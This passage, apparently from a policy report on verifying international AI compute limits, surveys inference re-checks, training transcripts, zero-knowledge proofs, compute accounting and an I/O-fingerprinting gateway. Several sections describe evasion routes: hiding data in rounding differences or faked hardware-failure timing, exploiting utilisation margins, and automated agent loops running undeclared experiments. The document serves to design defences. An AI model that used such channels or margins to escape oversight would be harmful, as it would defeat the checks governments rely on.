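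The verifier runs the prompt and the operator's answer through its own copy of the model in one pass, which is typically three to five times faster than generating the answer. At each position, it adds the same noise the operator used and checks which token it would have picked. It then records how far that token's score exceeds the score of the operator's token, which is zero if the tokens match. A difference of 0.02 is probably due to rounding, while a difference of 3 suggests a different model or setting. Because the verifier always continues from the operator's text, one mismatch does not invalidate the rest of the comparison.

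The verifier averages these differences over many tokens and compares the result with honest runs on acceptable hardware. More than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly in honest runs. The table shows roughly how many tokens the test needed to separate dishonest from honest runs almost perfectly on two 8-billion-parameter models.

| What the operator changed | Tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Weights stored in 4 bits instead of 16 | 100–500 |
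| A different random seed | 100–500 |
| The model's working memory of the text stored in 8 bits | 1,000–5,000 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | A few thousand at most |

Detection takes this many tokens because a slightly altered model still picks the same token more than 95 percent of the time. The test therefore works on a batch of answers but usually not on a single short one. On a third model, with 30 billion parameters, the basic version could reliably detect the change in temperature when the verifier used the same chips and software as the operator, but not when the honest runs came from different types of chip.

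The seed also makes the test harder to fool. A simpler test checks only whether the answers are about as probable under the declared model as that model's own answers would be. Karvonen and colleagues defeated it by adjusting the temperature of a 4-bit model until the average probability looked right, but DiFR still detected the substitution.

In another test, fingerprints of the values inside the model exposed 4-bit weights after only two tokens. This method needs no shared seed. However, an operator could write any text, run it through the declared model and produce perfect fingerprints. The fingerprints show that the text matches the model's internal values, but not that the model generated the text.

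DiFR requires no extra work from the operator during generation, but the verifier needs the weights, the seed and the exact sampling method. Karvonen and colleagues did not test speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a model by having a smaller one draft the text. If a batch passes, the verifier can estimate its compute from the number of tokens and the model's size. This estimate assumes that the operator ran the model only once per answer.

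### Training transcripts

A verifier can check the text that inference produces, but nobody can tell from a trained model's weights alone how much computation produced them. Researchers proposed "proof-of-learning" in 2021 to deal with this problem. The developer saves checkpoints during training, and a verifier repeats some of the training steps between them.

Shavit built his 2023 proposal for international inspections around such a record, which he called a training transcript. It would work like this:

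1. At random moments, the chip's firmware records a hash of the weights in its memory.
2. For each training run, the operator keeps the data, code, settings and regular checkpoints.
3. Inspectors choose a sample of chips and read their logs.
4. For each hash, the operator has to produce a transcript of a run that passed through exactly those weights.
5. The verifier re-runs parts of the transcript, checks that each leads to the next checkpoint within a small tolerance, and calculates the compute of the whole run.

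The hashes in the chip connect the transcript to a real machine. Without them, an operator could show inspectors an accurate transcript of a small training run while using the chips for a larger one.

Storing 100 checkpoints of a candidate model with 1 billion parameters takes 200 gigabytes in 16-bit numbers. The loop's budget allows more than 8,000 such models, so a full set of transcripts would take over 1.6 million gigabytes, not counting the other values that training software keeps for each weight. But the verifier could check three of a run's 100 segments using 3 percent of the run's compute.

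Later work has found weaknesses in the approach but has not replaced it. An operator might choose data or write code so that a false transcript passes the re-run, for instance by inventing a training history that needs little compute for weights it obtained another way. In 2025 Baker and colleagues still listed detecting such tricks as an open problem. Kimpson and colleagues object that these protocols depend on the operator's cooperation. Today's accelerators also lack the firmware that Shavit wanted.

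### AFTUNE: re-running small blocks

Jin and colleagues' system, AFTUNE, applies the same idea to commercial fine-tuning. A customer pays a cloud company to fine-tune a model and wants to know that the company did the work, but the customer isn't allowed to see the model's weights, and the model is too big for an enclave. AFTUNE therefore divides the training into blocks, each covering a few of the model's layers for a few training steps.

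1. During training, the company stores the values that pass between blocks, including the weights at the start and end of each group of steps. It sends the customer their hashes.
2. Afterwards, the customer chooses some blocks.
3. An enclave at the company's site loads the stored values for a block and checks their hashes.
4. The enclave recomputes the block, compares the result with the stored one and reports only whether they agree.

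The output of one block is the input of the next, and a single hash covers both, so an operator who invents the result of one block must also make the next block fit it. The full training runs at normal speed on ordinary accelerators, apart from the time needed to make the records.

| Model | Size of each block | Extra training time | Data stored per 2,048 examples | Time to check one block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
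| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 2 layers, 4 steps | 36% | 201 GB | 21 seconds |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 4 layers, 16 steps | 18% | 131 GB | 76 seconds |
| Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | 2 layers, 4 steps | 28% | 304 GB | 30 seconds |
| Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | 4 layers, 16 steps | 11% | 179 GB | 122 seconds |

The extra training time looks tolerable, but the storage may not be. At the lowest rate for the 14-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning on a million examples would produce about 87,000 gigabytes of records.

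Detection again depends on how many blocks are false. Jin and colleagues calculated that, for the Llama model, checking 5 percent of the blocks would have an 87 percent chance of catching a company that had skipped a quarter of the training steps. If the company had instead altered a tenth of the weights at a single step, checking half the blocks would have only a 50 to 75 percent chance of catching it. AFTUNE is therefore better at detecting skipped training, which matters more for compute receipts and budgets. The customer should also wait until training has finished before checking, because otherwise the company can watch when the enclave is busy and may guess which blocks are safe to falsify.

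AFTUNE can also check inference, but in those checks the rounding errors of bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, were about as large as some deliberate changes. Jin and colleagues recommend at least 32 bits, which might be very expensive for a commercial service because accelerators run much slower at that precision.

The scheme also depends on the enclave. A customer may trust an enclave in a cloud company's building, but a foreign government has less reason to do so because the operator has physical possession of the machine.

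### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a computation was correct without revealing the private numbers in it. The verifier needs to trust only the mathematics and the software that checks the proof, not a chipmaker or the operator.

1. The operator publishes a commitment to the model, which works like a hash of the weights.
2. It rewrites the model's calculations as equations in whole numbers.
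3. It runs the model and proves that it knows intermediate values that satisfy all the equations. In one common method, the verifier sends a series of random challenges, and a false result has almost no chance of surviving them all.
4. The verifier checks the proof, usually in seconds or less.

Making the proof takes the most computation. The table gives results that Xia and colleagues collected. The systems differ in security and settings, so the figures are not directly comparable.

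| Work proved | Speed | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| One pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens | 803 seconds | One A100 |
| One step of fine-tuning a small add-on to a model with 3 to 13 billion parameters | 122–249 seconds | One A100 |
| Text from a 270-million-parameter model | Up to 86 tokens a minute | A server without accelerators |
| Text from a 31-billion-parameter model | 53 tokens a second | One H100 |

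The last row comes from a company blog post that has not been peer-reviewed. If its results are correct, proofs of inference are much closer to practical use than the other rows indicate. The 803-second figure is for zkLLM, a 2024 system. Karvonen and colleagues repeat an estimate that zkLLM would need 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer, but that assumes a separate proof for every token. Newer systems prove a whole answer at once.

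Training remains much harder to prove. The fine-tuning proofs took about a thousand times as long as the steps themselves. At that ratio, proving all of the research loop's work would occupy its 1,000 chips for about 82 years, and proving one step in a thousand would double the loop's computing time. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems in use, rates proofs of inference as needing further research and reports that none of the four vendors it studied offers them.

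A valid proof may also be weak evidence of how much computation was done. Kimpson and colleagues cite 2026 work in which a "hollow" model could pass a proof of inference with little computation. The proof ties an output to a committed model, but the verifier still needs to know that this is the model the operator claims to use.

### Proofs of useful work

Some proofs are designed to show computational effort rather than a correct answer. In 1992 Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed making email senders solve a small puzzle for each message, which would take little computation for one message but a lot for a million. Bitcoin uses the same principle. Its puzzles have no other use, though Dwork and Naor had hoped for a puzzle that would.

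Komargodski, Schen and Weinstein (2025), in *Proofs of Useful Work from Arbitrary Matrix Multiplication*, build the puzzle into the main operation of AI, the multiplication of large tables of numbers called matrices. To multiply matrices A and B, a chip does the following:

1. It generates two noise matrices, E and F, from A, B and a public random seed.
2. It calculates (A + E) × (B + F) block by block and hashes the intermediate results.
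3. If the hash is below a set threshold, the chip has a certificate of work. This happens rarely and at random, so a large number of certificates indicates a large number of multiplications.
4. It subtracts the effect of the noise to get A × B.

The noise has a simple structure, so removing it takes little computation. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n³ operations, while removing the noise takes about n² × r, where r is much smaller than n. The relative overhead therefore shrinks towards zero as the matrices grow. Nobody has proved that a cheat can't find a shortcut, and the conference version of Komargodski and Weinstein (2026) still relies on a conjecture.

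Under that conjecture, multiplying matrices full of zeros takes as much effort as multiplying any others. This stops people from choosing easy problems, but it also means the certificate is the same whether or not the matrices have any use. *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) examined Pearl, a cryptocurrency network that uses the method, and found that its most popular mining software appeared to contain no code for running AI models. Tom's Hardware described the machines as performing random multiplications. A statistical check could distinguish random matrices from those of real models, but miners could easily defeat it by choosing the random numbers differently.

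These certificates show that an operator did at least a certain number of multiplications, but enforcing a compute budget requires evidence that the operator did no more than the permitted number. An operator could use the certificates to support a claim that its chips were busy, but not to show that they were busy with customers' requests.

### Receipts for self-evaluation

The attempts and scores in a research loop are mostly inference, so a verifier can check them with a test such as DiFR. If a 100-billion-parameter model produced the attempts and they average 2,000 tokens, checking 300 of them takes 1.2 × 10^17 operations, or about five minutes on one chip at 40 percent utilisation. The verifier can then rerun the scoring program on the same attempts. When an agent used outside tools, the operator has to save the results those tools returned, because a website or test server may return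 something different later.

Storing the models is harder because in reinforcement learning the weights change after every update, and the verifier needs the version that produced each attempt. One copy of a 100-billion-parameter model takes up 200 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, so 1,000 versions would need 200,000 gigabytes.

A zero-knowledge proof could confirm some scores without revealing the weights. Xia and colleagues describe a system that proves how well a committed checkpoint performs on inputs chosen by an auditor. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the parts of the calculation that the system covers took 131 seconds. The work needed to produce the proof does not depend on how long the model trained, but for the same reason the proof contains no information about the compute used in training.

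None of these checks shows how the operator later used a score. A re-run can confirm that a checkpoint solved 71 percent of a set of problems, but not whether the operator ran the test to decide if the model was safe to release or to choose the next experiment. Scores should appear in the transcript of a training run if they went into a weight update, and in the recorded prompt if an agent read them before proposing an experiment. But if a researcher looked at the result and changed the plan, there may be no computation to re-run. Enforcing a rule that treats safety tests and capability research differently would then require other evidence, such as interviews with staff.

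### Keeping the operator's secrets

Most of these checks require the weights, data or code, which the operator wants to keep secret. Zero-knowledge proofs avoid revealing them but require too much computation for large training runs. AFTUNE keeps everything at the operator's site, but the verifier has to trust the enclave there.

Baker and colleagues suggest re-running the chosen segments in a separate facility, a small "trusted cluster" that both sides can physically secure. The operator would bring the stored files for those segments, and only the result would leave the building. The 29 chips calculated above would be enough for the example loop. The operator's own chips would not need any new features.

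No such facility exists, and Baker and colleagues list building one as remaining work. Both sides would need to be confident that nobody had tampered with its chips, which is difficult if one side's companies made them. The facility would also be an attractive target for spies, particularly if it checked several companies' models. The operator could reduce that risk by supplying only the sampled segments, but each segment of a training run still includes a full set of weights unless the run is also divided by layer, as in AFTUNE.

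The facility would also need the right equipment, because DiFR detected small changes most reliably when the verifier's chips and software matched the operator's. A cluster that serves several companies might need a few of every type of accelerator they use. Some companies design their own chips and would have to supply them to the facility, so the verifier would be relying on hardware from the company it is checking.

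## Checking that no work was left out

Even if every receipt from the example site is true, the operator could have exceeded the budget by running a second research loop without submitting receipts for it. Re-running the listed work wouldn't reveal the second loop, because it only finds false entries among the receipts submitted.

The usual way to check for omitted work is compute accounting, in which the verifier compares the declared work with the total work the known chips could have done. If the declared work is genuine, the operator passes, as Scher and Thiergart explain, by showing that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation. Baker and colleagues prefer accounting for chips to accounting for electricity because electricity has many other uses.

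### The accounts of the example site

For one 30-day period, the accounting would go as follows:

1. **Count the chips.** Inspectors count 10,000 accelerators and install cameras to show whether any arrive or leave.
2. **Establish their capacity.** At 10^15 operations per second, the chips could execute at most 2.6 × 10^25 operations in 30 days. The verifier may want to test some chips itself, in case the chipmaker is helping the operator.
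3. **Check the declared work.** The operator declares 1.04 × 10^25 operations, of which 10^24 were for research. The verifier re-runs a sample.
4. **Subtract.** About 1.6 × 10^25 operations of capacity remain.
5. **Judge the remainder.** The verifier decides whether that capacity was really unused.

Even if the operator is honest, the remainder is more than 15 times the research budget, because chips at 40 percent utilisation leave most of their peak capacity unused. A hidden run of 10^24 operations would take up only 3.9 percent of the peak, so to notice it, the verifier must know how many operations the chips executed to within less than 3.9 percent of the peak. For a run a tenth as large, the error would have to be below 0.4 percent.

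Baker and colleagues describe three ways to narrow the remainder. The simplest is to assume that the declared work ran as efficiently as possible, and calculate how many chip-hours it needed:

chip-hours needed = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × best utilisation)

If the best achievable utilisation is 40 percent, the declared work needed 7.2 million chip-hours, which is all the site had. But if the operator's engineers had secretly reached 44 percent, they would have needed only about 6.5 million and could have run another 10^24 operations with the rest. An error of four percentage points is enough to hide a second loop. If the verifier cautiously assumed 55 percent, an honest operator at 40 percent could not account for 27 percent of its chip-hours. Baker and colleagues suggest helping such operators become more efficient, perhaps with compensation. Some would still have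 good reasons for low utilisation, such as answering customers quickly.

The verifier could instead estimate the executed operations from power readings. The lowest bound on undeclared work calculated earlier was a β of 0.059, for a single A100 under favourable assumptions. If that bound held for the whole site, which nobody has shown, it would leave 0.059 × 2.6 × 10^25, or about 1.5 × 10^24, operations unexplained, which is one and a half times the research budget. Without the two assumptions about the operator, β was 0.34, which would leave 8.8 × 10^24 operations unexplained.

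A third method counts chip-hours whose power or data-traffic pattern matches work the verifier has already confirmed. At 40 percent utilisation, a hidden run of 10^24 operations would take about 694,000 chip-hours, or 9.6 percent of the total, so this count can tolerate a larger error than a count of operations. But an operator might complete the declared work in fewer chip-hours while imitating its usual pattern. Baker and colleagues don't know how feasible that is. They suggest also using the patterns to check the utilisation estimate, because a trick that made the work more efficient might change its pattern.

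### Idle chips, repeated work and long periods

If inspectors disconnect and seal 1,000 spare chips, the verifier can subtract 2.6 × 10^24 operations a month from the site's capacity. It can't do the same for chips that are idle but switched on, because variation in idle power could hide work using up to 26 percent of an A100's capacity. On 1,000 idle chips, that would leave room for 6.7 × 10^23 operations a month. Sealing spare chips would make an operator's accounts easier to verify, but the operator may need those chips when customer demand rises.

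Recomputation leaves another gap, because a site could pass off other work as recomputation. If the whole site did training and claimed full recomputation, a quarter of its executed operations, or 2.6 × 10^24, could be other work. For the 1,000 chips in the research loop alone, the gap would be at most a tenth of that. Baker and colleagues propose capping the ratio of executed to required operations. Banning recomputation would close the gap but make training less efficient. Inference normally doesn't repeat operations, so it needs no allowance for recomputation.

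The length of the accounting period matters too. Over 360 days, a hidden run of 10^24 operations is only 0.3 percent of the site's capacity, and a margin of 5.9 percent leaves room for 1.8 × 10^25 operations, more than the EU's threshold for a single model. With daily accounts, the same margin leaves room for only 5.1 × 10^22 operations a day, but an operator who used it every day could reach 1.5 × 10^24 within a month. Deliberate use of the margin adds up in this way, whereas random measurement errors partly cancel out over many days.

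The verifier could also limit what the unexplained capacity can do. Scher and Thiergart favour restricting the data connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast connections to one another but only a slow one to everything else. The slow connection would be enough to send text to customers but not to share a large training run with other groups. This restriction would do little to prevent small experiments, because 128 chips at 40 percent utilisation could train one of the loop's 1-billion-parameter candidates in about 40 minutes.

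### Six layers of verification

Since each measurement has gaps, Baker and colleagues propose combining six largely independent layers of verification. In principle, any one layer, if complete, could check declared work, detect undeclared work on known chips and find hidden sites. They based their July 2025 working paper on existing research and 18 expert interviews, and described readiness in words without estimating it in years.

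| Layer | How it could reveal undeclared work | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip signs a record of every workload | Hidden flaws, or a chipmaker the verifier distrusts | Similar features exist, but attackers can probably defeat them |
| Network taps | Devices compare data passing between chips with the declared work | Encrypted data; links that are hard to reach | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware beside the chip |
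| Analogue sensors and re-runs | Physical readings show more work than the operator declared | Large margins of error | Needs sensors, secure facilities and better methods |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | A small, loyal group may keep the secret | Ready soonest |
| Staff interviews | Staff give inconsistent accounts | Staff may lie convincingly | Needs little preparation |
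| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted messages or hacking | Other countries cannot easily check the findings | Already in use for other agreements |

If a flaw in the chip let the operator forge its signed records, network taps and power sensors could still expose the work, because they are separate devices. The operator would need engineers to defeat those too, and one of the engineers might reveal it. But Baker and colleagues judge a system by its weakest part, because perfect accounting at known sites doesn't help if hidden sites are easy to build. An operator could also split a violation evenly between a known site and a hidden one, so they suggest setting each alarm at half the forbidden amount.

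The technical layers would be expensive. Precise measurement might need a sensor for every chip, which would mean millions of sensors. Replacing 4 million H100s that had faulty security features would cost about $120 billion at $30,000 each. Baker and colleagues expect that operators could get around these layers until research makes substantial progress.

The layers that depend on staff are the closest to ready, but automation weakens them. OpenAI's GPT-4 paper listed 287 contributors, and Google's Gemini paper listed 1,254. If agents run most of a project's research, far fewer people may know about it. Baker and colleagues suggest training AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them, though the operator could remove that training.

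The whole design also targets much larger projects than the example loop, which uses 1,000 chips for one month. Baker and colleagues define large-scale use as what thousands of chips can do over several months. They think chip features and network taps might work for some smaller projects, but that such projects could go undetected within the analogue sensors' margins of error.

### Recording everything that enters and leaves

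One of the more detailed network designs comes from Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. It would record all data entering or leaving a data centre. The difficulty is that neither side wants to rely on a processor that the other might have tampered with. The design handles outgoing data roughly as follows:

1. All data passes through a gateway on its way out.
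2. The gateway overwrites parts of each data packet's header that could carry a hidden message. It uses random numbers to which both sides have contributed, so neither can choose them.
3. It holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, since their timing could also carry a message.
4. It hashes the contents and sends only the hashes to the verifier, over an optical fibre. A splitter in the fibre gives the operator a copy of the light, so the operator can confirm that nothing else was sent.
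5. Later, the verifier picks some hashes, and the operator supplies the original data to a secure facility for checking.

Each side can use its own equipment to check the other's, and the splitter contains no processor that either would have to trust. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. They have not yet tested the complete design in practice.

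The gateway is meant to stop the operator from secretly sending the results of undeclared work out of the site, but it doesn't stop the work itself. It also doesn't limit hidden messages coming in, so the operator could still send instructions to a secret project. The site also needs physical monitoring, because a concealed radio or cable would bypass the gateway.

Some data could leak even through the outgoing channel. A check that re-runs a model's answers has to allow for small rounding differences, and an operator could use these to hide about 0.1 bits in each token. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a site with 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens per second, could leak 40 million bits per second, enough to remove a 1-terabyte model in under three days. At the same rate per chip, the 9,000 customer chips at the example site could leak a 1-billion-parameter candidate in about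 two and a half hours. Both figures are worst cases that assume the operator controls every answer. Making inference exactly repeatable would close most of this channel.

Research results can take up much less data than model weights. An operator could encode about 1,000 bits a day in the timing of faked hardware failures at the 200,000-chip site, which is too little to send model weights but enough to report which of several experiments worked best. An automated loop might not need to send results out, because its agents can read each score inside the site and start the next experiment. Cankaya and colleagues say that detecting such hidden work requires other methods, such as network taps between the chips.

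### Undeclared chips and sites

These checks apply only to sites the verifier knows about. Secret data centres can be small and hard to spot, so Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips instead of relying on a search for the sites. Inspectors would find the existing chips, register new ones at the few factories that make them, and monitor every chip until its owner destroyed it.

Random inspections could then test the register. If 0.1 percent of a million registered chips had gone missing, an inspection of 3,000 random entries would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one gap. The inspection would not find chips that had never been registered, so inspectors would also need reliable factory records. Chips sold before the register began are a particular problem, but Baker and colleagues think inspectors could trace many of them, and suggest satellite images, financial audits and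 suppliers' records as additional evidence. If an agreement limited only how many chips each party owned, this part of the system would be enough, because nobody would have to check what the chips were doing.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty mentioned earlier, would be far more demanding. Its researchers, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), want to postpone AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, because they consider the risk of human extinction unacceptable. The United States and China would lead a coalition to enforce these limits:

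| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training run above 10^24 operations | Prohibited |
| Training run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations | Requires approval and monitoring |
| Training run below 10^22 operations | Requires neither |
| More than 16 H100s, or equivalent chips, in one place | Allowed only at a monitored site |

Coalition countries would use supply-chain records, mandatory reports, electricity data, whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and inspections to find the chips. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to monitored chips. Tamper-resistant features in the chips might later reduce the number of inspections.

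A group of 16 H100s at 40 percent utilisation would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations, so one unmonitored group could not quickly complete a prohibited training run. But about 60 such groups could match the research loop's monthly compute. The loop's candidates take 1.2 × 10^20 operations each, far below the level that requires approval. The draft therefore also restricts research that advances AI towards superintelligence, and those restrictions would have to cover the loop because the compute limits would not.

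A lower chip limit would be harder to enforce without inspecting ordinary computers. By Baker and colleagues' figures, 100 high-end gaming processors have about as much computing capacity as 33 H100s, so about 50 would match the draft's limit of 16 H100s. MIRI's researchers think that the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but that better algorithms could weaken it. They also acknowledge that the political will to adopt it does not yet exist.

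### More assurance, fewer secrets

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven. Inspections could help identify underground tests, which earthquake sensors could not always distinguish from earthquakes, but they also gave opportunities to spy. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence-policy publication, argues that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt each government could accept, not technical findings. The treaty the two countries signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

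According to the article, a similar dispute is likely over AI. Better monitoring detects more violations but also reveals more about the inspected country. Limiting the data protects secrets but leaves doubts, which opponents of the agreement can use to demand closer monitoring. Even a series of total compute figures might show how often a company runs experiments. A rival could combine the figures with satellite images and hiring records, or store them until better AI systems could extract more information from them.

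At the example site, the verifier would have to reduce its error from 5.9 percent to below 3.9 percent to notice a second research loop. That would probably require more detailed data on clock speeds, utilisation and software. A competitor could use the same data to learn how efficiently the company trains its models.

One reply is that a well-designed system can separate the evidence of compliance from the secrets. Amodo proposes that the parties agree on a few narrow claims to check and keep everything else private. Under Baker and colleagues' proposal, a secure facility could report as little as a yes or no. The splitter in Cankaya and colleagues' gateway applies the same idea by letting the operator see exactly what the verifier receives. The War on the Rocks article also supports this separation but describes it as unproven against a hostile state.

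Tests may better show whether such checks can work. Lucid Computing, a start-up described in Amodo's article, has put monitoring equipment on racks of H100 servers for a government-funded team to attack. The team controls the test plan and publishes the failures. Scher and Thiergart note that inspectors with more physical access can often do without technology that is not ready, but such access also makes governments worry about spying.

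Another response is to make the agreement less demanding. The War on the Rocks article considers a treaty under which both countries could keep developing AI but would have to declare large training runs in advance. An undetected violation might then do less harm than under a strict cap, so the parties could perhaps accept less certainty about compliance. But a country that expected a small lead to become permanent would have little reason to give up the advantage of surprise.

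The parties would also need to decide how to handle inconclusive evidence. Suppose the example site cannot account for 5 percent of its chip-hours. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier first ask for an explanation, then inspect more of the relevant chips, records and staff. If doubts remained, it could ask for normally confidential information. In an extreme case, it could demand that the operator switch off some or all of its chips during the investigation, though this might also cut off the site's customers. The other parties could impose a partial penalty without conclusive proof, so that an operator could not carry out a large violation as a series of small, ambiguous ones.
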